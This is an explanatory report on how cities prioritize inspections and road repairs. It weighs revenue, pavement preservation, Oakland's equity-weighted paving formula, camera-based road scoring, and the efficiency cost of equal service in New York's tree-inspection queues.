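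The finding that ranking tax audits by dollars selects richer people probably doesn't carry over to city fines. Tax errors grow with income because there is more income to hide. A fine usually depends on the violation, and visible disrepair may be more common where people have less money. A city that ranked its cases by expected fines could easily put poorer homeowners first, or whoever is most likely to pay without a dispute.

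The amount recovered is also a fair measure of success for the IRS, because unpaid tax is the problem it is trying to find. Fines are a weaker measure for a city, because the city council sets the amounts, which may have little to do with the danger. If everyone obeyed the housing code, which would be the best possible result, the city would collect no fines.

### Should revenue count?

Revenue pays for staff, so a city that ignores it may end up with fewer inspectors and a longer backlog for everyone. Losing staff can also reduce revenue. IRS audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Permit delays reduce both permit fees and property tax, according to the State of Hawaii, which reports that Honolulu carried nearly 5,000 applications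 over from 2023 to 2024.

Honolulu also shows that a department can process more permits and collect less money. In roughly the first eight months of HNL Build, the department processed about 17,000 permits, up from about 12,000 a year earlier, while revenue fell from $24.6 million to $12.75 million. Few large commercial projects had cleared review, which explains part of the drop. But the 15 most valuable ones still waiting would bring in only a little over $200,000 in fees, less than 2% of the shortfall, so most of the drop must have another cause.

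The argument against counting revenue is stronger for fines than for fees. Suppose one landlord has blocked a fire exit and will clear it after a warning, and a homeowner can't afford to repaint and will get a citation every few months. A ranking by revenue would put the homeowner first, because the citations bring in money for as long as the house goes unpainted, while clearing the exit protects lives but brings in nothing. Such a ranking also leaves out the burden of enforcement on the people cited. Black and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their figures, which count the IRS's costs but not those of taxpayers, some of whom wait for refunds they need for rent.

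A city can manage its budget without letting revenue affect the order of cases. It can rank cases by danger, set permit fees high enough to pay for the reviewers, and check once a year whether it can afford the whole program. If it can't, the council can openly raise fees or cut the number of inspections, while still putting dangerous cases such as a blocked fire exit first.

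## Which roads should be repaired first?

A worn road costs more to repair the longer it waits, while a permit application takes about the same amount of work to review in August as in May. The order of repairs therefore affects not only who waits, as in Kleinrock's queues, but also how many miles of decent road the city can afford.

### How a street wears out

Engineers score streets on the *pavement condition index*, or PCI, which runs from 0 to 100, with 100 for a newly paved street. Inspectors record cracks, ruts, potholes and other damage, according to the City of Oakland's *Paving FAQ*. Agencies divide the scale into slightly different bands. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 70 or more is good, 60 to 69 is fair, 50 to 59 is at risk, 25 to 49 is poor, and below 25 is failed, according to the Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Bay Area Pavement Earns ‘Mid’ Marks*.

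Road damage usually starts with cracks. Water leaks through them and weakens the base underneath, the cracks spread and join, and eventually the surface breaks up into potholes. Filling a pothole doesn't repair the base, so the street keeps getting worse.

The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *The Pothole Report* (2018) shows pavement condition falling slowly at first and then quickly. A street loses 40% of its quality over the first 75% of its life and another 40% over the next 12%. If it lasts 20 years, the first drop takes 15 years and the second less than two and a half. Work that costs $1 before the rapid decline costs at least $5 after it.

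In Los Angeles, too, repairs cost more as streets deteriorate. Sealing the surface of a good street costs about $30,000 per lane mile, resurfacing a worn one costs $190,000, and rebuilding the worst costs up to $500,000. These figures come from *LA stopped repaving streets*, an analysis by Mercer and Vredevoogd for the advocacy group Streets For All.

Engineers therefore often advise a city to treat streets in fair condition before failed ones. They call this *preservation* and the opposite policy *worst first*. All 109 Bay Area jurisdictions use the commission's StreetSaver software, which ranks possible treatments by cost-effectiveness, selects the best ones the budget allows and defers the rest. This ranking follows the same logic as the c-mu rule, but uses dollars instead of days of work.

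### One failed street or five fair ones

Suppose a city has six streets of equal length, one failed and five fair, and gets $500,000 for repairs every five years. Each payment covers either rebuilding the failed street or resurfacing all five fair ones at $100,000 each. An untreated fair street fails after five years. A resurfaced street needs resurfacing again after five years, and a rebuilt street needs it after ten. If the city doesn't resurface either kind when it's due, the street fails five years later.

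| Period | Usable streets, worst first | Usable streets, preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Years 5 to 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Years 10 to 15 | 3 | 5 |

Repairing the worst streets first gives better results for five years because it keeps every street usable. Then the five neglected streets fail together, and fixing everything would cost $2.5 million, compared with $1 million under preservation. If we add up the number of usable streets each year, preservation has the higher total from late in the seventh year. A mayor who cares about the next four years could therefore reasonably choose worst first, while an engineer who cares about the next twenty could reasonably choose preservation.

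The people on the failed street have a different complaint, which is that under preservation the city never repairs their street because the same $500,000 always does more good elsewhere. Rebuilding it would take an extra $500,000 at the start. The city could then keep all six streets usable on its ordinary budget until year 10, and for $600,000 per round after that.

El Cerrito, a small city near Oakland, did roughly this. Its voters passed a sales tax for streets in 2008, and the city also borrowed money. Its PCI rose from 48 in 2006 to 85 in less than five years. By 2017, keeping its streets in steady condition cost $1 million a year, down from $1.3 million.

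There is solid evidence that late repairs cost more, but weaker evidence on how fast untreated streets fail. FHWA, the federal highway agency, wrote on an older page that hard facts in favor of preservation were still elusive, apart from anecdotes. Mercer and Vredevoogd used smooth curves in their model but found the real data on age and condition scattered. The speed of failure greatly affects which streets should come first. If the five fair streets in the example would take ten years to fail, the city should rebuild the failed one now and resurface the others at year 5, which would give it six usable streets for the whole decade.

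### Oakland's two-part formula

Starting in 2007, Oakland, California, followed something like the preservation policy, putting 80% of its paving money into major streets and 20% into its worst local ones. *Three Year Pavement Prioritization Plan* (Russo, 2019), a report to the city council by the head of the transportation department, gives the results. By 2018, more than 60% of major street miles were in good or excellent condition, up from 47% in 2012. Over the same six years, the share of local street miles in poor condition rose from 27% to 60%.

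The policy was useful because major streets carry most trips, including bus trips. But the 20% for local streets was never enough, and the city had no ranked list for spending it. Instead, the city relied on council members' recommendations, residents' complaints and street condition.

In May 2019 the council adopted a three-year, $100 million plan that reversed the split, with 75% for local streets. Most of the local money, $63.8 million, went to nine planning areas by a formula:

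area's share = (its share of local street miles in poor condition + its share of the city's underserved residents) ÷ 2

"Underserved" covered people of color, low-income households, people with disabilities, households with severe rent burdens, people with limited English, and young and old people. The last column below shows what each area would have received based on street condition alone.

| Planning area | Median income | Share of poor miles | Share of underserved residents | Money under the formula | Money by condition alone |
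|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central/East Oakland | $43,000 | 18% | 29% | $15.1 million | $11.5 million |
| Eastlake/Fruitvale | $45,000 | 17% | 28% | $14.5 million | $10.8 million |
| West Oakland | $37,000 | 6% | 8% | $4.6 million | $3.8 million |
| North Oakland/Adams Point | $76,000 | 19% | 14% | $10.7 million | $12.1 million |
| North Oakland Hills | $158,000 | 16% | 2% | $5.7 million | $10.2 million |

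Across all nine areas, the equity half of the formula moved roughly $9.5 million, or about 15% of the money it covered. Nearly half of that came from the North Oakland Hills. More than half of the shift would have happened if the city had simply counted all residents, because the hills have a lot of road and few people. The change in the split between major and local streets was much larger, with funding for local streets rising from about $2 million a year to $25 million.

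Within each area, staff chose the worst streets near schools first, then the other streets in order from the lowest score until the money ran out. Oakland therefore preserved its major streets but repaired its worst local streets first.

### What Oakland paved

*2019 3-Year Paving Plan Year 3 Update* (Kelley, 2023), a report to the council, says the city paved 121.2 miles in three years, or 97% of its 125-mile goal. That percentage slightly overstates progress because the 121.2 miles include streets that the city, utilities and others added along the way. With those additions, the plan came to 151.8 miles, and the total paved was 80% of that.

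The results by area didn't follow the formula closely either. Central/East Oakland got 35.8 miles against 31.1 planned, but the North Oakland Hills, the richest area, exceeded its target by the largest percentage, with 11.8 miles against 8.4. West Oakland got 10.2 of its 13.0 planned miles and downtown got 3.2 of 9.7. Kelley attributes the delays on major streets, including two downtown, to longer design work, coordination with outside funders and a shortage of staff for public outreach. One of the downtown streets was due to get protected bike lanes, which needed more design and consultation. A hillside street that needs only new asphalt is easier to finish. So an equity weight applied in planning can lose some of its effect if the streets in poorer areas need more complicated work.

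OakDOT, the city's transportation department, reported that the share of local streets in poor condition fell from 60% to 53%, the first decline in ten years, while major streets also improved. But spending had tripled, and almost any formula would have improved the streets with that much money.

Oakland kept the formula in its 2022 five-year plan and used it to divide $171.1 million, according to the California State Auditor's *Oakland Weights Its Distribution of Funding for Pavement Maintenance and Rehabilitation* (2024). The main revision reserved 4% of the local program for preventive maintenance so that newly paved streets wouldn't deteriorate, as the City of Oakland's *2022 Five-Year Paving Plan* shows. In the plan's first year the city paved 25.1 miles, 46% of its goal, and the citywide pavement condition index fell from 58 to 57. The next year it paved a record 47.0 miles, according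 to Rowan's *2022 5-Year Paving Plan Annual Report* (2024). By fiscal 2025 the index had reached 60, but staffing remained a problem, with 22% of the department's jobs vacant, according to the City of Oakland's *Vehicle Registration Fee Annual Program Compliance Report* (2025).

### San Diego and Los Angeles

San Diego's 2024 pavement plan used a "best value approach", which stretched the budget by improving streets that weren't as bad. Residents of District 4, a lower-income and mostly Black and Latino area, noticed that after ten years of the plan, their streets would still be worse than those in wealthier District 5 already were, according to KPBS's *City of San Diego aims to make street improvements more equitable* (2026).

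The city now aims to spend at least 43% of its yearly paving money in communities it classes as having equity needs. That matches their share of the street network, which KPBS notes is closer to equality than to equity. Equal spending per mile buys less improvement where more of the streets need rebuilding. The city exceeded its minimum in 2026, when 52% of the streets it selected were in those communities. It has also lowered its goal for the whole network from "satisfactory" to "fair" for lack of money.

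Los Angeles went further in protecting its better streets. From 2019 to 2024 it spent less than 15% of its pavement preservation budget on the streets in the worst condition. That budget fell from $141.4 million in 2020 to just over $70 million in 2025. Preservation is a good policy if a city can afford it, but a city that can't keep up with its fair streets has more failed ones every year and still has no money to rebuild them. Mercer and Vredevoogd project that the city's average PCI will fall from 71 to 47 by 2035.

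Los Angeles has also been avoiding certain streets because resurfacing them would require other construction. Federal law requires cities to upgrade curb ramps when they resurface, and Los Angeles puts the cost at $50,000 per ramp. A 2024 ballot measure, Measure HLA, also requires the city to install planned bike, bus and walking improvements. The city responded in 2025 by repairing only parts of streets. City lawyers believe this doesn't trigger the ramp requirement, but it costs about twice as much per lane mile as resurfacing. In 2026 the city turned to streets without sidewalks. Many were in well-off suburban areas and already in good condition, according to Linton (2026), in *L.A. City Shifts Repaving Practice (Again)*.

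*Nine Districts Have Seen Zero Repaving This Year* (Linton, 2026) found that three of the 96 resurfacing projects the city finished in July and August 2026 were on streets with sidewalks, and that nine of the 15 council districts got no repaving. Linton is fighting the city in court over the ballot measure, and two months is a short period, but the counts come from the city's own list of projects. Avoiding ramps and bike lanes was enough to produce this pattern, even if nobody decided to favor richer neighborhoods.

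### What road cameras add

All of these rankings depend on knowing what condition the streets are in. Oakland surveys its pavement every two to four years, and between surveys its software estimates how much each street has aged. In *A new AI-powered tool could speed up road assessments* (Sukel, 2026), Jaime Hernandez, who chairs a highway pavement committee for civil engineers, says that assessments take a lot of labor and that it is hard to get data in real time and at traffic speed.

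Cameras on vehicles could find potholes that residents don't report. *AI-Enabled Road Condition Monitoring*, by Vijaya Sankar, Huang and Jahanshahi, describes a system that detects surface defects in images collected across a city and converts them to standard condition scores. Every street the cameras cover is scored the same way, whether or not anyone there calls 311.

State highway departments are adopting the technology quickly. Alabama's uses Blyncsy, which applies AI to dashcam images from many vehicles. More than 80% of state transportation departments have deployed it or are considering it, according to an executive at Bentley Systems, which sells it, in ENR's *Cameras, AI and Sensors Bring New Tools for Road Inspection*. That figure includes departments that haven't adopted it. Dashcams record only where people drive, so quiet residential streets may rarely appear. Cameras on garbage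 trucks, like those in Dallas, would avoid this problem.

For preservation, it also matters which defects the software detects. San José's pilot, which ran from December 2023 to July 2024 and mainly covered one council district, tested the detection of hazards such as potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Pilot Project in San José Evaluated if Automated Object Detection Could Increase* (2025). This is useful for safety, but by the time a street has potholes, its base is already damaged and cheap treatments are no longer enough, so a city that wants to save money needs software that finds early cracks.

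Atlanta credits AI with helping to cut downtown potholes by 60%, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta says AI is helping cut downtown potholes by 60%* (2026). Crews may well be filling holes sooner, but a pothole count can't show whether the pavement is lasting longer.

A condition score alone isn't enough to decide which road to repair first. Suppose two streets both score 55. One carries 10,000 vehicles a day, and the other carries 500 but has a school, a bike route and many older people on foot. Their order depends on how the city weighs drivers against everyone else. The headline of an Associated Press story, *AI-powered cameras mounted on cars and street sweepers are spotting road hazards* (McMurray, 2025), leaves out this choice when it goes on to describe the cameras as "deciding what to fix first".

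One common approach is to minimize the total cost to the road agency and road users, as in *Economics of road maintenance* (2023) by BITRE, an Australian government research bureau. If "users" means only drivers, who pay for worn tires and extra fuel, the first street easily ranks higher, and a wheelchair user who can't get across the second street adds nothing to the total.

Better data could worsen the effects of a narrow goal. Mercer and Vredevoogd argue that Los Angeles has treated its average PCI as the goal for decades, which rewards repaving streets that are already in good shape. A weekly camera survey would help a city with that goal identify those streets more precisely.

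### Arguments over equity weights

SPUR's *The Politics of Potholes in Oakland* (2019) noted that Oakland's plan drew objections even though it tripled spending on streets. In an early survey of about 200 people, respondents with incomes above $100,000 were more likely to call the approach unfair. Half of the respondents who called it unfair lived in one zip code. The final count passed 300 responses, most of which called the plan fair, according to the City of Oakland's *2019 3-Year Paving Plan Development Process*. Some were glad that the city wouldn't favor the "squeaky wheels". The city didn't use a random sample, so the results are a better guide to who disagreed than to how many people did.

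The critics' best argument is that a road's condition already measures need. Over half the street miles in the North Oakland Hills were in poor condition, and a broken axle costs the same there as anywhere. A formula based on condition alone would give every mile in poor condition the same priority.

One reply is that residents are a better unit than miles. The hills have about 380 residents for each mile of local street and Central/East Oakland has about 1,400, so the same bad mile affects far more people in the second area. Counting residents accounts for more than half of the money the formula moved. Justifying the rest requires a further claim, either that a dollar of paving does more good for people with less or that the city owes them for past neglect. The first claim seems right to the extent that a $600 repair bill that is a nuisance to one household would make another miss a rent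 payment. The city's own answer is partly legal, because the 2016 ordinance for the bond that paid for much of the plan required it to consider equity.

In Oakland, equity weighting only divided money between areas. Engineers may blame it for wasting money on failed streets, but the expensive choice was to start with the worst streets within each area. The city could have kept the same shares and spent more of each on preservation. That would have left some of the worst blocks in East Oakland unpaved for longer, so residents there might reasonably have preferred the plan they got.

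Planning areas also don't reflect the circumstances of everyone who lives in them. A low-income renter in the hills lives in an area that loses money under the formula, while a well-off homeowner in West Oakland lives in one that gains. Smaller areas would reflect residents' circumstances better but would split the budget into amounts too small to repave much at a time. Oakland's staff chose areas smaller than council districts and larger than neighborhoods.

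## How much speed does equal service cost?

Oakland's equity formula moved about 15% of the paving money it covered, but nobody can say how much good pavement the city gave up, because it couldn't pave the same streets under two formulas. Tree inspections are easier to test because a computer can replay a year of requests under different policies and compare the waits, as Liu and Garg did for New York. How much equal service slows a city's work depends on what "equal" means, and cities use the word in at least four ways.

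### Four meanings of equal service

Suppose one inspector covers two neighborhoods that send in the same number of requests. Eastside's are about broken tree limbs, weighted 10 per day of waiting, and Westside's are about lifted sidewalk slabs, weighted 4. All visits take the same amount of time, so under Kleinrock's law the inspector can shorten one neighborhood's average wait only by lengthening the other's. Say the two averages always add up to 14 days.

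| Meaning of equity | Eastside wait (limbs) | Westside wait (slabs) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal waits | 7 days | 7 days |
| Equal burden per request (weight × wait is 40 in both) | 4 days | 10 days |
| More service for greater need (Westside has many frail residents, so each slab counts 1.5 times) | about 5 days | about 9 days |
| Redress for past neglect (last year Eastside waited 5 days and Westside 9) | 9 days | 5 days |

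A city could defend any row as fair. The last row is temporary, because once the two-year totals match, the city has to pick one of the other three.

In economics, *horizontal equity* means that "those who are in all relevant senses identical should be treated identically". *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes that line from a 1980 textbook by Atkinson and Stiglitz. People mostly disagree about what is relevant. If only danger is, two equally cracked limbs should get the same wait in any borough. *Vertical equity*, which Black and colleagues applied to tax audits, means treating different people appropriately differently. Need and redress both rely on it, because they take the neighborhood into account as well as the limb.

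Need and redress can be hard to tell apart. NYC Parks plants street trees in the hottest areas first, which could be either. Trees shade about 19% of New York's "environmental justice" areas and 26% of the rest, according to Secret NYC, a local news site. Planting in those areas first responds to need if the reason is heat, and is redress if the reason is that the city planted too little there before. Both reasons give the same order today, but redress would justify it only until the shade was equal, while need would justify it for as long as those areas were hotter.

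### Thirty queues

Liu and Garg mostly use the second meaning, burden per request. Their model has 30 queues, one for each combination of New York's five boroughs and six categories of tree request: hazards, illegal damage, removals, pruning, root and sidewalk problems, and everything else. The city divides a fixed number of daily inspections among the boroughs, and each borough guarantees a share of its inspections to each category. When one category has nothing waiting, its share goes to the others.

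The wait in a queue depends on its spare capacity, which is the number of visits it can get each day minus the number of requests it has to inspect. If requests arrive at random and visit lengths vary as in the earlier one-inspector example, the chance that a request is still waiting after z days is at most

e^(−spare capacity × z)

To promise that 90% of inspections will happen within z days, the city sets the chance of a longer wait to 0.1, which gives z = 2.3 ÷ spare capacity. If a queue gets 16 requests a day and inspectors can make 18 visits, the spare capacity is 2 visits a day, so the city can promise 90% of inspections within 1.15 days.

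The cost of a request is again its weight multiplied by the days it waits, with 100 days for one that nobody ever inspects. Two totals follow from these costs:

- The efficiency loss, G, is the cost per request times the number of requests, added up over all 30 queues.
- The equity loss, F, compares boroughs within each category. It takes the highest cost per request minus the lowest, and adds up the six gaps.

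The city minimizes a mix of the two, with γ (gamma) as the weight on the citywide total:

L = γG + (1 − γ)F

G counts every request, so Queens has much more influence on it than Staten Island. F does not depend on request volume, so bad service in Staten Island counts as much as bad service in Queens. But F would be perfect even if the city ignored every request in every borough, because all the gaps would be zero. For this reason, the theoretical version of the model picks the most efficient policy among those that make the gaps zero.

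### Why the quieter borough waits longer

When γ is 1, the best promised time for a queue is proportional to

1 ÷ √(requests inspected per day × weight)

so a queue with four times the weighted volume gets half the wait. A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose two boroughs have requests of one category and equal weight. The larger has 16 a day and the smaller has 4, and the city can make 23 visits, which leaves 3 to spare. If the larger borough gets x of the spare visits and the smaller gets y, the total delay is 2.3 × (16/x + 4/y). Moving a little capacity to the larger borough helps as long as 16/x² is greater than 4/y². The two are equal when x is twice y, so the larger borough gets 2 spare visits and the smaller gets 1.

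| Policy | Visits a day (larger, smaller) | Promised time, larger borough | Promised time, smaller borough | Total delay (requests × days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 18, 5 | 1.15 days | 2.30 days | 27.6 |
| Equal promised times | 17.5, 5.5 | 1.54 days | 1.54 days | 30.7 |
| Equal borough totals | 18.4, 4.6 | 0.96 days | 3.84 days | 30.7 |

The most efficient policy makes people in the smaller borough wait twice as long for the same kind of problem. Equalizing the waits takes only half a visit a day away from the larger borough and raises total weighted delay by 11%. This proportional increase from the most efficient policy to the most equal one is called the *price of equity*. It would be zero if both boroughs had the same weighted volume, because the most efficient policy would already give them equal waits.

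The last row shows how much the result depends on the definition of equity. It gives each borough the same total delay, but the smaller borough has a quarter of the requests, so each request there is delayed four times as long. Liu and Garg tried an equity loss based on borough totals. It penalized the Bronx and Staten Island, which have fewer requests, so they switched to comparing requests.

The square-root rule also disadvantages places that under-report. Suppose the smaller borough has as many damaged trees as the larger one, but its residents report a quarter as many. Under the efficient policy, the city then promises them slower service on the problems they do report and never hears about the rest. New York doesn't fit this pattern neatly at the borough level. The repeat-report research found that Queens residents report each problem more slowly than Manhattan residents do, but Queens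 still sent in 30,004 requests in 2019 against Manhattan's 5,514, presumably because it has so many more trees. If Queens residents reported problems as readily as Manhattan residents, the city would promise Queens even faster service under the efficient policy.

### Replaying 2019

The theory assumes that the city can keep up with the requests it chooses to inspect and that requests arrive at a steady average rate. Neither is quite true in New York, where storms bring surges, so Liu and Garg tested policies in a simulation built on 75,076 real requests from 2019. Each day, the program adds that day's requests to the queues and divides up the number of inspections the parks department actually made that day, according to the policy under test. Simulated inspectors mostly take the oldest request first, as real inspectors did. Every few weeks, the program drops some of the waiting requests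 at rates the policy sets.

A search program tried 3,200 policies to find the most efficient one and another 3,200 to find the most equitable. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) treats the effort of finding the best policy under a fairness requirement as a drawback of fairness, separate from lost speed. Here the search is done once for a staffing plan that may last years.

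This table gives the results, with past practice set at 1 and lower numbers better:

| Policy | Efficiency loss (G) | Equity loss (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Past practice, 2019 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Most efficient | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 0.447 |
| Most equitable | 0.902 | 0.426 |

All three simulated policies did better than the department on both measures, so in 2019 the city could have improved speed and equity together. It would have to trade one for the other only after fixing the waste. Compared with the most efficient policy, the most equitable one raises the weighted total by 12.8% and cuts the gaps between boroughs by about 48%. The balanced policy cuts the gaps by 46% and raises the total by only 1%, which makes it the most useful result.

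Making service more equal slowed inspections only slightly here, largely because the worst gaps were in small boroughs. The most efficient policy inspected 55% of Manhattan's requests for tree removal, compared with 94% of Brooklyn's. It inspected 84% of Staten Island's reports of illegal damage, compared with nearly all of them elsewhere. The balanced policy raised Manhattan's figure to 79% and Staten Island's to 100%, which took few visits because the two boroughs together send in about a fifth of the requests.

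An earlier version of the paper also took policies chosen using 2019 data and tested them on requests from 2021 and 2022, skipping 2020 because a tropical storm dominated that year. The balanced policy beat past practice by 12% and 14% on efficiency and cut the equity loss by 77% and 90%. The equity figures overstate the policy's advantage, because that version measured only gaps in delay, and the department's own delays had become very uneven. In 2021, the median wait for root and sidewalk requests that inspectors reached was 235 days in Queens and 40 days in Manhattan. The efficiency gains are better evidence that the policies weren't just fitted to one year.

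### What the better policies give up

The simulated policies score well partly because they ignore most requests of some kinds. This table shows the share of requests that get an inspection:

| Requests | Past practice | Most efficient | Balanced | Most equitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards, Queens | 84% | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| Hazards, Manhattan | 73% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Roots and sidewalks, Queens | 64% | 7% | 11% | 11% |
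| Roots and sidewalks, Brooklyn | 66% | 29% | 26% | 100% |
| Roots and sidewalks, Manhattan | 15% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

More hazards get inspected, which is surely an improvement. But even under the policy labeled most equitable, the chance of an inspection for someone in Queens who reports a lifted slab falls from 64% to 11%, while someone in Brooklyn is certain to get one. A calculation from the published delays and inspection rates suggests that the roots and sidewalks category accounts for about three quarters of the inequality left under that policy. Service is nearly equal in the other five categories. Roots and sidewalks have the lowest weight, 4 against 10 for hazards, so closing that gap counted for less in the search.

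Liu and Garg write that dropping many low-priority requests may be inevitable at this staffing level, and that a city that dislikes the result can change the objective and accept longer waits elsewhere. When they raised the 100-day penalty for ignoring a request, the policies dropped even more of the low-weight requests. With a fixed number of visits, some requests have to go without, and a larger flat penalty only makes it more important that those are the ones with the lowest weights. They suggest a penalty that rises with the share of a category the city ignores, so that the first few dropped requests add little to the penalty and the last few add a lot. The parks department's own remedy is to set aside some months and extra staff to clear low-priority requests.

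### More inspectors, or one shared pool

Equalizing waits adds less delay when the city has more capacity. In the two-borough example, it adds 3.1 request-days to the total delay. If the city could make 25% more visits, its spare capacity would rise from 3 visits a day to 8.75, and equalizing the waits would add only 1.1 request-days. Liu and Garg ran their chosen policies with 25% more inspections and also found that the trade-off shrank substantially in absolute terms. They didn't search again for the best policies at the higher staffing level, so a new search might find better ones.

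Extra staff don't always lower the price of equity in percentage terms. In the example it stays at 11%, because they shorten all the waits in the same proportion. It falls only if the city also ignores some requests. Suppose the two boroughs ignore the same share of their requests, two a day in all. At a penalty of 100 days each, these add 200 to every total in the example without changing anyone's wait. The price of equity then drops from 11% to 1.3%, or to 0.5% with the extra staff. A high penalty for ignored requests can therefore make the price of equity look small by inflating the total it is measured against. Ignored requests make up most of G in the New York simulation too, so the 12.8% depends partly on the 100-day penalty. When Liu and Garg tried 200 days, they could still beat past practice on both measures, but the size of the trade-off changed.

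New York has been moving toward central control of its inspectors, which would let a crew with little work in the Bronx help in Queens. In the simulation, pooling all the inspectors improved efficiency by only about 5% and did little for equity, while setting better priorities and borough staffing improved efficiency by 20%. The simulation also left out the extra time crews would spend crossing the city, so the real gain from pooling would probably be smaller. Pooling should help more after a storm, when requests can rise tenfold and pile up in a few neighborhoods. Liu and Garg advised the department to leave ordinary dispatching largely as it was and work on sharing crews in emergencies.

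### The price under other weights

The weights in the study, which run from 4 to 10, reflect the department's sense of what matters and not just the danger inspectors recorded. On a 12-point scale, inspectors' average ratings ran from about 7 for hazards to between 4 and 5 for roots and sidewalks, so a hazard looked about 1.5 times as dangerous. The study's weights make it count 2.5 times as much. Liu and Garg kept the same policies and scored them again with other weights:

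| Weights | Price of equity | Most efficient policy compared with past practice |
|---|---|---|
| All categories equal | 0.4% | 2% worse |
| Average recorded risk | 5.3% | 4% better |
| The study's weights | 12.8% | 20% better |
| The study's weights squared | 31.6% | 41% better |

Squaring turns 10 and 4 into 100 and 16, so hazards count far more than anything else. Moving a hazard visit for the sake of equity then causes a larger loss. The more weight a city puts on danger, the more it gives up by choosing the most equal policy.

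In the first row, past practice does well when all the weights are equal, which suggests that the department had been treating categories more alike than its staff said it should. The 20% efficiency gain therefore depends on accepting the study's weights. The equity gains depend less on them. In every row, the balanced policy cut the gaps by at least 40% compared with past practice, and its weighted total was never more than 2% above the most efficient policy's.

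### From simulation to practice

New York hasn't tried any of these policies. The parks department was still redesigning its deadlines when Liu and Garg last revised the paper, and it hadn't used the results. The published deadlines, which allow longer for hazards than for illegal tree damage, didn't reflect what crews did. In Queens in 2019, the median hazard that got an inspection waited 1.5 days, and the median damage report waited 26. Under the model, a city can't set deadlines and staffing separately, because the spare capacity in each queue determines which deadlines the city can meet.

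The main analysis measures delay by the median, which does not show how long the slower half of requests took. For Brooklyn's hazards in 2019, the median was 4 days, but a quarter of the inspected requests took 38 days or more. A policy could lower the median without shortening those longer waits. Liu and Garg repeated the search using the 75th percentile and again found policies that beat past practice on both measures.

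Comparing boroughs also hides gaps within them. Queens has more than two million residents, and its average could equal Manhattan's even if one part of Queens waited longer than another. When the earlier version of the paper mapped costs by census tract, most tracts did better than under past practice, and the maps for the most efficient and most equitable policies looked more like each other than like the old one. But the search never tried to equalize tracts. Doing so would probably slow service more than equalizing boroughs, because small areas differ more from one another than boroughs do.

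### Other places where equity was cheap

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani had already found small trade-offs in four quite different programs. One is close to a city inspection queue. San José can't inspect all of its roughly 4,500 apartment buildings and other multiple-unit properties every year, so the researchers built a model that predicts which ones have serious violations. The other three programs chose people for mental health outreach in a Kansas county, students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and school fundraising projects in need of help.

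Rodolfa and colleagues measured equity by *recall*, the share of cases with a real problem that a program reaches. San José's early models reached a larger share of dangerous buildings in higher-income neighborhoods than in lower-income ones. The researchers kept the number of inspections the same but gave each group its own cutoff score, chosen to make recall equal on past data. When they tested the new cutoffs on later data, the hit rate changed by less than one percentage point in all four programs.

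The reason is probably that buildings near the cutoff are much alike. If the last building on the list has a 51% chance of a violation and the next one down has 50%, swapping them means finding an average of 0.01 fewer violations. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that such swaps work best when resources are scarce. A program that reaches only the top of the list has many real problems on both sides of its cutoff, while one that goes further down has to make larger changes to equalize recall.

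That differs from Liu and Garg's finding that equity requires giving up less speed as capacity grows, because the two measure different things. Extra inspectors shorten waits, so there is less delay to share out, but they don't necessarily make the next building on a ranked list more likely to have a violation. The evidence for the suspicion is also thin. When Rodolfa and colleagues varied the length of the outreach list in Kansas, the hit rate was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every length they tried.

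*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) found a similar result for electricity. It simulated a grid operator that has to cut some customers' power, and sharing the cuts under a strong fairness rule reduced efficiency by at most about 4%.

### When equity gets expensive

Newer work gives reasons for caution. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, studied what happens to two groups with different average risk scores when a program helps only those at the top. They prove that, as help becomes scarcer, the ratio between the groups' chances of getting it grows roughly as

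e^(t × ρ × Δ)

where t is the cutoff score, ρ (rho) is how accurately the program ranks people, and Δ (delta) is the difference between the groups' averages. In their simulation the averages are half a standard deviation apart. With perfect ranking, that makes people in the higher-scoring group about 1.5 times as likely to get help when half of everyone does, and nearly 4 times as likely when one person in a hundred does. With very noisy ranking, the second figure is only about 1.3, because luck gives the lower-scoring group a chance.

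Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in records from a Toronto child welfare agency and from US breast cancer patients. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) also traces disparities to the structure of priority systems, not only to the models inside them. But a wide gap isn't always unfair. In the cancer data, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of dying, so a ranking that favored them would send scarce treatment to the people in most danger. The formula also doesn't measure what would be lost by closing a gap.

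What a city gives up for equal service depends heavily on how much it knows about each group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this loss can grow without limit when capacity is tight and the city knows one group much less well than the other. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 buildings, 100 of them with a serious violation. The city's records identify every building with a serious violation in the first group but none in the second, so each visit in the second group has a 10% chance of finding one. The city can make 110 visits.

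| Rule | Visits to the well-documented group | Visits to the other group | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most violations | 100 | 10 | 101 |
| Equal recall | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Proportional fairness | 55 | 55 | about 60 |

Equal recall had almost no downside in San José, but here it finds a fifth as many violations. To reach the same share of bad buildings in both groups, the city has to leave 90 known dangerous buildings alone. *Proportional fairness* is a compromise that maximizes the product of the two groups' results, so it never leaves one group with nothing, but it also doesn't sacrifice a large gain in one group for a tiny one in the other. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove an upper limit on how much it can reduce the total benefit. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), which studies a different fairness rule, finds that nearly all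 of the benefit can disappear in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and New York's tree inspections are far from them. The city has about as much information on hazard reports from Queens as on those from Manhattan, and inspectors give them similar ratings in every borough, so moving a visit between boroughs sacrifices little speed. A score trained on past inspections, like Chicago's, is closer to the example because it has the least data on places inspectors rarely visited or rarely cited. Much of the speed lost to equal service there comes from missing information, which a city can reduce by inspecting some of the poorly documented buildings at random and recording the results.

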